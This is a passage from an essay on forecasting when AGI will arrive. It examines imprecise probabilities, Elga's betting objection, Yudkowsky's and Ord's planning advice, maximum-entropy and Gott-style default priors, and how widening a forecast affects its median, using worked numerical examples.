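Using a set of distributions can also make learning impossible. Somebody who claims to know nothing about whether AGI will arrive by 2036 might include every probability from 0 to 1. Evidence that is four times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't raises a probability of 20% to 50%, and one of 50% to 80%. But lower probabilities in the set rise to replace these, so the set still covers everything from 0 to 1, however much evidence arrives. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a fair description of complete ignorance but thought such sets had little practical use. He recommended starting with a slightly smaller set, which does allow learning. Defenders of sets therefore have to exclude the most extreme distributions, and they need some knowledge to decide which those are.

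Learning something can even make a range wider. The philosopher Roger White imagines a statement about which an observer knows nothing. Someone writes either the statement or its denial, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They paint over the coin so that nobody can see which side is heads, and toss it. Before seeing the result, the observer gives heads exactly 50%. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. The chance of heads is now the chance that the statement is true, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer would be just as uncertain if the denial had landed facing up. Defenders answer that each committee member has reasoned correctly, since a member who is sure of the statement ought to conclude that the coin landed heads. They are right about that, but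 it is still odd for a person to know in advance that looking at the coin will change their estimate from exactly 50% to a range from 0 to 1.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's own objection concerns action. It works with the three forecasts above, if the person who holds them as a set cares only about money and expects money to keep its value after AGI. Someone announces that they will offer two bets, one straight after the other:

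- Bet A loses $10 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, and rejecting both gains nothing, so nobody should reject both. A person with a single probability never will, because Bet A is favourable to anyone who puts the chance of AGI below 60%, Bet B is favourable to anyone who puts it above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

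The result can be different for a person who uses a set of distributions. Several leading theorists of imprecise probability allow a person to choose any option that at least one member of the committee thinks best. Ines would reject Bet A because she expects to lose $3.75 on it, and Oskar would reject Bet B because he expects to lose the same amount. The person may therefore follow Ines on the first bet and Oskar on the second, and gain nothing.

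Elga considers several stricter rules and rejects them all. The person could bet as though the true probability were the midpoint of the range, here 39.5%, but that brings back the exactness the set was meant to avoid. They could drop Oskar's and Mei's forecasts once they have rejected Bet A, but then a choice would change a belief without any new evidence. Or they could treat Bet B as compulsory if they have just rejected Bet A and optional otherwise. But someone who has rejected Bet A and someone who never heard of it face the same payoffs on Bet B, so Elga sees no reason to treat them differently. He concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities.

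Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule that Elga had counted among those that let a person turn down both bets. Under this rule, a person chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, applies the rule to the two bets, and her reasoning carries over to the AGI figures. The person thinks ahead to the second offer. If they have accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees $5, while stopping there has an expected value as low as −$3.75, so they will accept. If they have rejected Bet A, accepting Bet B has an expected value as low as −$9, so they will reject it too. The choice about Bet A is therefore between $5 and nothing, and they accept both bets. Elga has conceded this point.

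Mahtani objects that this defence requires people to predict their own later choices. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities can't do this, because their betting will be unstable. She thinks a defence may still be possible, but not an easy one. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply more directly that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and they allow that a rational person could turn down both bets.

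A foundation's staff could make the same mistake with grants. They might reject a quick project because AGI may be decades away, then reject a slow one because AGI may be close, even though funding both would have been better than funding neither whenever AGI arrived. They can avoid this by judging the grants together. Elga's argument gives planners who can do that more reason to avoid making decisions one at a time than to invent an exact probability.

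### Yudkowsky's two-year policy

Yudkowsky also declines to offer a distribution, but because he thinks putting his intuitions into numbers would make them worse, not because he thinks ignorance forbids one. When asked for his median, he answers that he has "literally not tried to force my brain to give me a median year". He adds that this is no defence, since he must either have some implicit distribution or be acting incoherently and defeating his own purposes. The closest he comes to a date is a remark that AGI built by a method as inefficient as today's would probably arrive before 2040 (he puts three question marks after the year), because a better method would otherwise have replaced it.

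This places Yudkowsky nearer to Elga than to the defenders of sets of distributions. Elga requires a person's choices to fit some single distribution, and Yudkowsky accepts that his should. He doubts only that he can find the numbers by introspection, or that they would be much use if he could.

So he recommends a policy instead. People without special knowledge of the timing should plan on getting at most two years' warning of AGI, and less if they aren't watching closely for signs. His main evidence is how badly people predicted the timing of the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon. He also uses a joke to explain why a planner may not need a date. Suppose the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if that law were exact, people who didn't know the IQ needed today couldn't calculate when the world would end. They would know only that the danger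 was growing and that somebody should deal with it.

Oskar, whose median is 2046, could adopt the two-year policy without changing any of his probabilities, because two years is not a forecast. He would only have to drop any plan that relies on seeing AGI coming five years ahead, and start now on any essential preparation that takes longer than two years. But two inventions are a small sample, and Yudkowsky offers no argument that AGI will arrive with as little warning as they did.

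### Ord's advice on planning

Ord recommends a single broad distribution, and in his Forethought essay he asks people to plan for all of it. He warns against two mistakes. An official who hears that the experts are unsure may pick whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because the experts also think it may not. Or the official may wait for the experts to agree, and Ord expects that by then there will be time only for crude, hurried measures.

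Because the world is least prepared for early arrival, he advises hedging by putting somewhat more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much and in effect be betting on an early date.

They should also prepare for a late arrival, when the world could look very different. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, and other companies may lead the field. Ord therefore suggests relying less on the people now in power, and avoiding statements that would discredit the speaker if nothing dramatic has happened by then. He also defends projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or completing a doctorate. A book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in that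 time at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for the chance of transformative AI.

One reader of the essay replied that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and because work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AGI comes early. He also gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years, which would halve the value of the book. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the probabilities, and adopting a broad distribution doesn't resolve it.

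### Testing the plan instead of predicting the date

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the policy research organisation RAND, starts from a proposed plan. Lempert (2019) argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous when the world is changing fast. Analysts who use his method simulate how the plan would turn out in a very large number of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan or decide in advance how to respond if those conditions appear. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in almost all of these futures to one that does best in the most likely future.

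*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes the same approach for AI, using thousands of generated scenarios instead of the one to three that look most probable. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) makes the related recommendation that national security leaders be ready to adapt their plans this decade, whether they are optimistic or sceptical about AI. Analysts usually test a plan against individual futures, but they can also test it against each distribution in a set and look for a plan that does acceptably under all of them.

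### One five-year project

Suppose a researcher must decide at the start of 2027 whether to begin a five-year project. It will be worth 100 if she finishes it before AGI arrives, and nothing otherwise. She could instead do a quick project that is worth 80 regardless of when AGI arrives. Or she could split the long project into two stages, the first worth 65 at the end of 2028 and the second worth another 30 at the end of 2031, for a total of 95 instead of 100. The table shows the expected value of each choice under the three forecasts.

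| | Five-year project | Quick project | Two-stage project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's forecast | 75 | 80 | 81 |
| Oskar's forecast | 87.5 | 80 | 88 |
| Mei's forecast | 98 | 80 | 94 |

If the researcher shares Ord's distribution, she gives AGI a one in five chance of arriving before she finishes the five-year project, which makes that project and the quick one both worth 80. His advice to hedge would break the tie in favor of the quick project. The two-stage version is worth about 85 on his figures, so if she has thought of it, she should choose it.

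If she holds the three forecasts as a set and considers only the first two options, her answer depends on her decision rule. The quick project has the better worst case, 80 against 75. But it is 18 worse than the five-year project if Mei is right, while the five-year project is at most 5 worse than the quick one, if Ines is right. Under robust decision-making, she would now look for another option, and the two-stage project is never more than 4 below the best option under any of the three forecasts.

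Yudkowsky doesn't apply his policy to projects like this, but its implications are fairly clear. If the researcher learns at the end of 2028 that AGI is two years away, she can't finish the five-year project, which has three years left. With the two-stage version, she already has something to show. But she can't use the policy to decide how much the split is worth. Splitting the project means giving up 5 here. If it meant giving up 50, she would have to ask how likely AGI is within five years, and so rely on the implicit probabilities that Yudkowsky would rather not state.

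In many cases she wouldn't need any of this. If the quick project were worth 40, the five-year project would beat it comfortably under all three forecasts and under Ord's. Ord thinks it is not unusual for a person's best option to be several times better than their next best.

That agreement depends on whose forecasts she includes. If she adds a forecaster as sure of AGI by 2030 as Amodei was, the five-year project is worth almost nothing under that forecast, and only the quick project does acceptably under all of them. Leaving that forecaster out means judging the forecast too unlikely to plan for, which is still a judgement of probability, though a much rougher one than Oskar's 12.5%.

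## What maximum ignorance about an arrival date implies

Ines, Oskar and Mei can each give a reason for their forecast. Humbali's argument depends on a forecast for somebody who has no reasons at all, and he assumes that such a forecast exists and that anybody who can calculate an entropy can find it. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, a leading advocate of maximum entropy as a rule for choosing probabilities, recognized in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that the rule couldn't produce such a forecast on its own.

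### Entropy depends on a base measure

Jaynes wanted a method by which two people with the same information would always assign the same probabilities. When the possibilities form a definite list, such as the faces of a die, he thought maximum entropy might prove to be the final answer. The forecaster takes the most spread-out distribution that agrees with everything they know. Time is continuous, however, so a forecaster first has to decide how to divide it up. Jaynes showed that entropy then has to include a base measure. For dates grouped into periods, his formula becomes:

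H = −Σ p log₂(p/m)

Here p is the probability of a period and m is the weight the base measure gives it. If every year has a weight of 1, this is the ordinary entropy over single years.

The choice of weights can reverse which of two forecasts is more spread out. Suppose Petra and Luis are both sure that AGI will arrive within 31 years. They divide that time into five periods, each twice as long as the one before: year 1, years 2–3, years 4–7, years 8–15 and years 16–31. Petra gives every year the same probability. Luis gives every period 20%, spread evenly over its years.

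| | Petra | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, equal weight per year | 4.95 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Entropy, equal weight per period | 1.79 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Median wait | 15.5 years | 5 years |

Petra's forecast is more spread out than Luis's if years count equally, but less spread out if periods do. A forecaster who followed Humbali toward higher entropy would therefore end up with a later median under one set of weights and an earlier one under the other. Luis's way of dividing time is also a natural one, since people who are unsure of a waiting time by some multiple, as many AGI forecasters are, think in roughly the same way.

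Jaynes also showed that when a forecaster knows only the earliest and latest possible dates, the distribution with the highest entropy is the base measure itself, rescaled to add up to 100%. Maximising entropy therefore gives the forecaster back the weights they started with, which were already a forecast. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested "minimum updating" as a better name for the rule, since it keeps a forecaster as close to the base measure as their information allows.

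Humbali uses two base measures without noticing. He gives every year equal weight when he compares the entropy of Eliezer's distribution with that of OpenPhil's. Later, he says that nobody could be much more uncertain than a person with a median thirty years away. That is false if every year has equal weight, because Eliezer's 50,000-year forecast then has far more entropy. It would be true if the base measure were Humbali's own distribution, but every distribution has the highest possible entropy relative to itself, so Ines could make the same claim for hers.

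### Unlimited time has no most spread-out distribution

Suppose Humbali went back to counting years equally and stuck to it. An even spread over N years has an entropy of log₂ N bits, which is 6.6 bits for 100 years and 13.3 bits for 10,000. Each doubling of N adds one bit, and since the future has no known end, a forecaster can always find a more spread-out distribution than the one they have chosen.

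The forecaster also cannot spread the probability evenly over all future years. The probabilities must total 1, but the total is infinite if each year gets the same positive probability, however small, and zero if each year gets zero. Statisticians call a set of weights with an infinite total an improper prior. They sometimes use one as an intermediate step in a calculation, but it does not give a probability that AGI arrives by 2040.

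Cutting the future off at some enormous date doesn't help. Ordinary computer arithmetic can represent numbers up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. An even spread over that many years has an entropy of 1,024 bits and implies that every star will almost certainly have burned out before AGI arrives.

This also undermines the idea that a broader forecast is closer to ignorance. The entropy of Oskar's forecast is 1.5 bits higher than that of Ines's, but both fall infinitely short of the entropy of equal weights on every future year. Oskar's forecast is still broader, but that is hardly a reason to think he claims to know less.

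A most spread-out distribution does exist for a forecaster who knows the average waiting time. By Jaynes's general solution, if years count equally and the mean wait is M years, the highest-entropy distribution is the exponential one:

P(AGI within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/M)

An exponential distribution with a mean of 50 years has an entropy of about 7.1 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for an even spread over 100 years with the same mean. But the forecaster needs a basis for choosing 50. Anyone who gives AGI even a 1% chance of never arriving, as Davidson's version does, can't supply a finite mean.

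### Cards and years

Jaynes explains when equal weights are right. His basic principle is that a person who has the same information about two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. If someone shuffles a pack of cards thoroughly and then swaps the names of the seven of clubs and the queen of hearts, a person guessing the top card faces the same problem as before, so the two cards must have the same probability. The same holds for any other pair, so each card gets a probability of 1 in 52.

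Unlike renaming the cards, swapping the years 2027 and 2126 changes the problem. AGI can first arrive in 2126 only if researchers fail for another 99 years, and those who succeed will have had 99 more years to work on it. Even a person who knows nothing about AI knows this. Shifting every date ten years later also changes the problem, because the forecaster knows that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

Jaynes looked for other changes that would leave an ignorant person's problem unchanged. Suppose two observers have no idea how long a process takes, and they time it with clocks that run at different speeds, so that one observer's numbers are all, say, ten times the other's. Since both know equally little, their distributions over those numbers must have the same form. This is possible only if the weight on a duration t is proportional to 1/t. The total weight between a and b is then proportional to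 log(b/a), so the range from 1 to 10 years counts as much as the range from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already proposed these weights, known as the Jeffreys prior. They too are improper, because there are infinitely many factors of ten both above and below one year.

These weights are appropriate for AGI only if the forecaster has no idea whether it will take seconds or billions of years. Someone who has heard only that an unnamed event hasn't happened yet might be that ignorant. But anyone who knows that the event is engineers building a machine also knows that engineers' careers last a few decades, that sponsors lose patience sooner, and that no engineering project has run for a million years.

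Jaynes concluded from his examples that a bare claim of complete ignorance is "too vague to define any mathematically well-posed problem", and that the forecaster has to specify which changes would leave the problem the same. Humbali never does this, and he can't do it while claiming to work without extra assumptions.

For somebody who doesn't even know whether AGI is possible, Jaynes's method puts most of the weight on chances of success near 0 and near 1. He asked what a person should believe about an unknown chance of success, p, before seeing any trials. To make the question precise, he imagined a population whose members had heard so much conflicting information that new evidence would change individual opinions but leave the overall spread of opinion the same. The weights that describe this population are proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). According to Jaynes, Laplace's rule, which weights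 all values of p equally, describes somebody who already knows that both success and failure can happen.

He defends the result with the example of an unlabelled chemical in a jar. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist concludes at once that the rest will too. Someone who reasoned this way about AGI, counting each year since 1956 as a trial, would have 70 failures and no successes, and would put nearly all the weight on a yearly chance of zero. A person who began totally ignorant about whether AGI is possible would therefore be nearly certain after 70 years that it isn't. Hardly anyone is that ignorant, because human brains already show that general intelligence is possible.

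### Four candidates

A forecaster who still wants a default can put limits on the improper weights or assume a mean. The table shows four ways to do so, counting the wait from the end of 2026.

| Distribution over the wait | Median | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 100 years | 50 years | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Even over 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
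| Exponential, mean of 50 years | 35 years | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Equal weight per factor of ten, 1 to 1,000 years | 32 years | 33% | 49% | 67% |

In the last row, the range from 1 to 1,000 years contains three factors of ten, so each gets a third of the probability. The median is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, √1,000, or about 31.6 years.

The candidate distributions differ in how years without AGI change the forecast. The even spread over 100 years makes AGI certain by 2126, so each year without it raises the chance that it arrives the next year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the median moves only from 2076 to 2081. Under the exponential distribution, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year stays at about 2% however long people have waited, so the same ten years without AGI move the median by ten years, from 2061 to 2071.

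If each factor of ten in the waiting time gets equal weight, failure to build AGI is strong evidence that it is hard. Ten years without AGI eliminate a third of the probability and move the median from 2058 to 2126. Choosing between these distributions therefore requires a view on how much to learn from a decade of failure, and it would be odd for someone with no information to have one.

The median in the last row is almost exactly Humbali's thirty years, but it depends entirely on the limits. If the longest possible wait is 10,000 years instead of 1,000, the median becomes 100 years. If the longest wait stays at 1,000 years but the shortest is a month instead of a year, the median becomes 9 years. Jaynes's argument gives no reason to prefer one pair of limits over another.

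### Gott's rule

None of the four candidates uses the time people have already waited, the one fact that even a very ignorant person might know. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that uses only this fact. He traced it to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Since nothing was special about the timing of his visit, he reasoned, there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

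The same reasoning applies to the period without AGI. Suppose that this period has lasted T years so far and will last D years altogether. If the present is not a special moment, the fraction that has already passed, T/D, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. AGI arrives within the next t years if D is less than T + t, which means that T/D is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), so:

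P(AGI within t years, after T years of waiting) = t / (t + T)

The formula gives a probability of one half when t equals T, so the median wait always equals the time already passed. Laplace's rule for yearly trials is almost the same, but adds 1 to the denominator.

Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argued that Gott had misapplied a sound idea. The physicist accepted that a person who finds something in progress, and has no idea when it began, should think it equally likely to be at any point in its life. But Gott knew when the Wall had gone up. Once somebody knows the age, Caves argued, they should take whatever they believed beforehand about how long such things last, rule out the durations that are already too short, and rescale the rest. If S(x) is the probability that the forecaster originally gave to a wait longer than x years, the calculation is:

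P(AGI within t years, after T years of waiting) = 1 − S(T + t)/S(T)

This matches Gott's rule only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x. The forecaster must have thought from the beginning that a wait of more than 140 years was half as likely as one of more than 70, and that each further doubling of the wait halved the probability again. Somebody who started with different beliefs should get a different answer. For example, Davidson's starting chance of 1 in 300 gave AGI a much lower probability by 2036 than Gott's rule would have.

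Caves showed that assuming S(x) is proportional to 1/x is right for a person who can't identify any time scale in either the past or the future. The corresponding weights on the total duration D are proportional to 1/D², whereas Gott had defended his rule with the Jeffreys prior, 1/D. The extra factor matters because an observer who arrives at a random time is more likely to find a long-lasting thing in progress than a short-lived one, an effect Gott's calculation left out.

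So people can apply the idea of having no time scale in two ways, with very different results. Suppose AI research is 70 years old and a forecaster uses Caves's method to update each set of weights. With 1/D², the median wait is another 70 years. With 1/D and an upper limit of 10,000 years on the total duration, the median wait is about another 770 years. Without an upper limit, 1/D gives zero chance of AGI in any finite period.

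The rule fails badly wherever there is an obvious time scale. It gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday an even chance of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied only to a dog drawn at random from the list. Caves reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

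The paper also discusses a case more like AGI, in which people were waiting for an event. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If all 30 major-league clubs had the same chance each year, the figure would have been 26%. The team won in 2005, though one win doesn't settle which figure was better. Caves's reason for doubting the lower one is convincing: players, managers and owners all change within a few decades, which limits how long a club stays bad, and Gott's rule doesn't account for that.

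AGI also has time scales of this kind. The price of computation has fallen steadily for decades, the number of researchers has grown, and the ambitious technologies on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years. Caves advises using Gott's rule only when nobody can identify a time scale, so it suits someone who doesn't know these facts.

### Where the clock starts

Gott's rule also requires a starting date. Yudkowsky's 50,000-year forecast counts from the emergence of our species, but one could equally well count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, or from 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) began to dominate AI research.

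| Clock starts with | Wait so far, and median further wait | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human species | 50,000 years | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| The Dartmouth workshop | 70 years | 12.5% | 30% | 59% |
| Deep learning | 14 years | 42% | 68% | 88% |

The median date is thus about the year 52,000, 2096 or 2040, depending on the starting point. Gott put the age of our species at 200,000 years, which would quadruple the longest wait in the table. If the real work began with ChatGPT in late 2022, the median is about 2030.

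Choosing a starting date requires a view about when AGI became possible. A forecaster who starts with the human species has to count thousands of years of farming and metalworking as failed attempts at AGI. Starting in 1956 means counting years when the best computers were far weaker than a modern phone. Starting in 2012 makes sense if deep learning, or something that grows out of it, will lead to AGI, but whether it will is one of the main questions on which forecasters disagree. A person who knew nothing about AI would have no way to choose among the three dates.

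Eliezer says that the 50,000-year forecast gives about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years, which is fair under any of three distributions. Gott's rule gives 50,000/51,000, or 98%, an exponential distribution with the same median gives 98.6%, and an even spread over 100,000 years gives exactly 99%.

That doesn't follow from the median alone, though. A forecaster who gives equal weight to each factor of ten between 1 year and 2.5 billion years also has a median of 50,000 years, but gives AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 1,000 years and a 21% chance within 100. Humbali could have escaped Eliezer's trap by giving his 50,000-year forecaster this distribution. But he would have had to stop weighting years equally, and so give up his calculation that Eliezer's forecast was the more confident one.

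### The defence of a default prior

Despite all this, Jaynes kept the idea of complete ignorance. He thought that rejecting it because nobody is ever completely ignorant would be like rejecting Euclid's geometry because no physical object is a point. In his view, reasoning from evidence needs a state of no information, just as arithmetic needs a zero.

That is a good argument for having an agreed starting point, even an imperfect one. If Ines and Oskar start from the same default and end up with medians twelve years apart, they can go through the evidence that changed each of their estimates and find where they disagree. If they start from their own priors instead, they may never learn whether they disagree about the evidence or about where to start. A default also makes it harder for forecasters to choose a prior that leads to the answer they want.

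If many people apply Gott's rule at random moments during many different waits, half of them will be in the first half of their wait, as the rule implies. Caves accepts this, and it is why Gott insisted on a dog drawn at random. So a person who can't tell their own case from the others has some reason to use the rule.

People may not ask about AGI at random moments in the wait for it, though. Far more people are asking in the 2020s when AGI will come than asked in the 1960s, partly because AI has improved. If interest grows as arrival approaches, most people who ask are nearer the end of the wait than the rule assumes, and its dates are too late for them. If interest mostly follows fashion, the rule needs no such correction.

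The wide intervals these defaults produce are less of an advantage than they look. Counting from 1956, Gott's 95% interval for AGI runs from 2028 to 4756. Anyone could write down such a range without a theory, and it is almost impossible for it to be wrong. Caves made the same complaint about Gott's prediction that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would publish for between 3 and 4,800 more years.

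A defender could also point out that several of the defaults roughly agree. The even spread over 100 years, the exponential distribution, the equal weights per factor of ten, and Gott's rule starting in 1956 all put the chance of AGI arriving within thirty years between 30% and 49%. That may be precise enough for somebody planning a career.

But they agree because each has a scale of roughly a century built in, through the length of the spread, the mean, the limits or the starting date. The even spread over 10,000 years and the clock that starts with the human species express ignorance at least as well, and they put the chance well below 1%. A defender who dismisses those two as silly is relying on knowledge of how long it takes people to invent things. That is sensible, and Davidson used the same kind of knowledge to choose his starting chance.

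## Whether widening a distribution moves its median later

A forecaster might widen a forecast because of a record of overconfidence or a flaw in the model behind it. Worked examples show that some ways of widening move the median later and others don't, though Humbali takes it for granted that the median will move later. All the waits below run from the date of the forecast.

### Widening around a fixed median

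The lognormal distribution suits forecasters who are unsure of a wait by a multiple. It assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If the median wait is m years and the spread is s, then:

P(AGI within t years) = Φ(ln(t/m) / s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A spread of 0.5 puts about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of 1.65 of the median, and a spread of 1.2 puts it within a factor of 3.3. For a median of 15 years:

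| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 15 years | 15 years |
| 80% interval | 8 to 28 years | 3 to 70 years |
| AGI within 5 years | 1.4% | 18% |
| AGI after more than 50 years | 0.8% | 16% |
| Mean wait | 17 years | 31 years |
| Entropy, by single year | 5.0 bits | 6.2 bits |

Widening this distribution doesn't move its median, m, because the logarithm of t/m is zero when t equals m, and half of a bell curve centered on zero lies below zero however wide it is. But compared with the narrower forecast, the wider one gives AGI about thirteen times the probability of arriving within five years and about twenty times the probability of taking more than fifty.

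The mean does move, from 17 years to 31, because a 200-year wait adds ten times as much to it as an equally likely 20-year wait. So if "expecting AGI later" refers to the average wait, Humbali is right about this forecaster. But the wider forecast gives a 73% chance that AGI arrives before its mean, so the mean is a misleading guide to when to expect AGI.

Distributions other than the lognormal can also widen without moving their medians. Ines kept her median when she spread the later half of her probability out to 2100. In a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue, davidad points out that a forecaster can raise the entropy without limit by spreading that half further and further into the future.

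### What the forecaster keeps the same

A forecaster need not keep the median fixed when widening a distribution. Some people think first of the most likely date, and others of an average. The table shows the narrow forecast widened to a spread of 1.2 in three ways, each of which holds a different figure fixed.

| | Median | Most likely wait | Mean | Within 5 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
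| Narrow forecast | 15 years | 12 years | 17 years | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Wider, same median | 15 years | 4 years | 31 years | 18% | 16% |
| Wider, same mean | 8 years | 2 years | 17 years | 34% | 7% |
| Wider, same most likely wait | 49 years | 12 years | 101 years | 3% | 50% |

The same increase in spread can leave the median unchanged, almost halve it, or more than triple it. Humbali's intuition may come from the last row. It is natural to picture the date when AGI seems most likely and then add the things that could delay it, and a forecaster who widens a distribution this way will get a later median. But this treats the most likely date as the part of the forecast to trust, and a forecaster who trusted their median instead would not move it.

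### The floor at the present

One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a forecaster who puts 99% of their probability on a single day in 2030. Doubt would spread that probability equally to earlier and later dates, leaving the median unchanged. But the reader then noted that AGI can't arrive in the past, so any probability that would have moved to dates before today has to move later instead.

The problem becomes significant when the median is close and the spread is large. Another reader, khafra, had suggested a bell curve over dates, cut off at the present, as the natural way to represent ignorance. Its standard deviation matters a great deal. Here is a bell curve centred five years away, with everything before today removed and the rest scaled up to 100%.

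| Standard deviation | Median wait | Within 1 year | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.0 years | 1.7% | 0% |
| 5 years | 6.0 years | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 9.0 years | 5.2% | 10% |
| 20 years | 15.5 years | 3.2% | 38% |

Humbali is right about this forecaster. With a standard deviation of ten years, 31% of the original curve lay in the past. Removing that part leaves 69%, and the new median, which divides the remainder in half, is nearly nine years away.

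The calculation also makes sense as an update on the years that have passed without AGI. Suppose someone estimated long ago that AGI would arrive at the start of 2032, give or take ten years, and it is now the start of 2027. The wait has ruled out the early part of their forecast, so their median should now be the end of 2035. If their estimate had been give or take two years, they would have learned almost nothing from the same wait.

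In his comment, davidad described a slightly different process, which raises entropy step by step in the most direct way. This spreads probability outward exactly as heat spreads through a metal bar, and the present acts as a barrier at one end that reflects probability back. For a forecast that starts as a single date five years away and spreads to a standard deviation of ten years, the median is 7.6 years away instead of 9. He agreed that the median keeps moving later for as long as the process continues.

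The floor has much effect only if the median is near compared with the spread. If the bell curve is centred 30 years away, as Cotra's median was, and has a standard deviation of ten years, the floor moves the median by less than a week. The floor therefore mostly affects people who expect AGI soon, the same people Humbali wants to correct.

For widening to move the median later, the forecaster must also be unsure by a number of years rather than by a multiple. Someone who thinks AGI is five years away, but could be wrong by a factor of three, allows for a wait as short as 20 months or as long as 15 years. Dividing a wait by three, however many times, never puts the arrival date in the past, so ruling out past dates has no effect and the median stays at five years. The kind of uncertainty depends on where the estimate came from. A date read off a trend in hardware prices can be wrong by a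 number of years, while an estimate of how much work remains is more likely to be wrong by a multiple.

### Mixing in a fallback

A forecaster who allows for the possibility of a bad model will usually widen by mixing, so that a fallback distribution gets some of the weight. Suppose the model spreads AGI evenly over the next 20 years, and the forecaster gives 20% weight to a fallback that spreads it evenly over the next 60. For the first 20 years, the chance of AGI within t years is:

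0.8 × t/20 + 0.2 × t/60 = 0.0433t

The mixture reaches 50% after 11.5 years, compared with 10 for the model alone. The fallback's median is 30 years, so a weighted average of the two medians would give 14, a much larger shift. Most of the change is at the late end, where the time to a 90% chance of AGI rises from 18 years to 30.

Now give the same fallback the same weight in a different forecast, one that spreads AGI evenly over years 30 to 50.

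| | Early forecast | Early forecast with fallback | Late forecast | Late forecast with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 years | 11.5 years | 40 years | 39.2 years |
| 80% interval | 2 to 18 years | 2.3 to 30 years | 32 to 48 years | 30 to 48.5 years |
| Entropy, by single year | 4.3 bits | 5.0 bits | 4.3 bits | 5.0 bits |

Both forecasts gain exactly the same amount of entropy, but one median moves later and the other earlier. The fallback gives AGI a 17% chance by the early forecast's old median and a 67% chance by the late one's, on opposite sides of the 50% that decides the direction. The size of the move follows from the same figure:

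change in median ≈ w × (50% − F(m)) / (yearly probability near m)

Here w is the weight on the fallback and F(m) is the fallback's probability of AGI by the old median, m. The early forecast's median moves by 0.2 × 33.3% / 4.33%, or 1.5 years. The median moves further when a forecast puts less probability on the years around it, so forecasts that are already broad shift more than narrow ones.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives Tsvi's forecast, which has a late median of about 2075. He allowed for model uncertainty by raising his near-term probability, which could only move his median earlier, if it had any effect.

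A fallback can also move the median only so far. With a weight of 20%, the most extreme late fallback would give AGI no chance for centuries. The mixture then reaches 50% when the model alone reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. By the same reasoning, the most extreme early fallback moves the median to the date when the model reaches 37.5%. For the model that spreads AGI over 20 years, those dates are 12.5 and 7.5 years away. At the same weight, even Eliezer's 50,000-year forecast would move the median by only 2.5 years, although it would move the date by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving from 18 years away to about 50,000. The limit disappears only when the fallback's weight reaches half, which means the forecaster thinks the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

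If Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that her model is wrong, her median of mid-2034 can move by at most 15 months in either direction. If she uses Oskar's forecast as her fallback, her median moves by only nine months, to March 2035, but the date by which she gives AGI a 90% chance moves by seven years, from the end of 2039 to the end of 2046.

### More entropy and an earlier median

Lukas Finnveden, another of Yudkowsky's readers, observed that it is very easy to construct a forecast that has more entropy than Cotra's, looks less confident and still puts AGI earlier. The forecaster moves probability from Cotra's peak around 2050 to earlier years, especially the next few, which she was fairly confident would pass without AGI.

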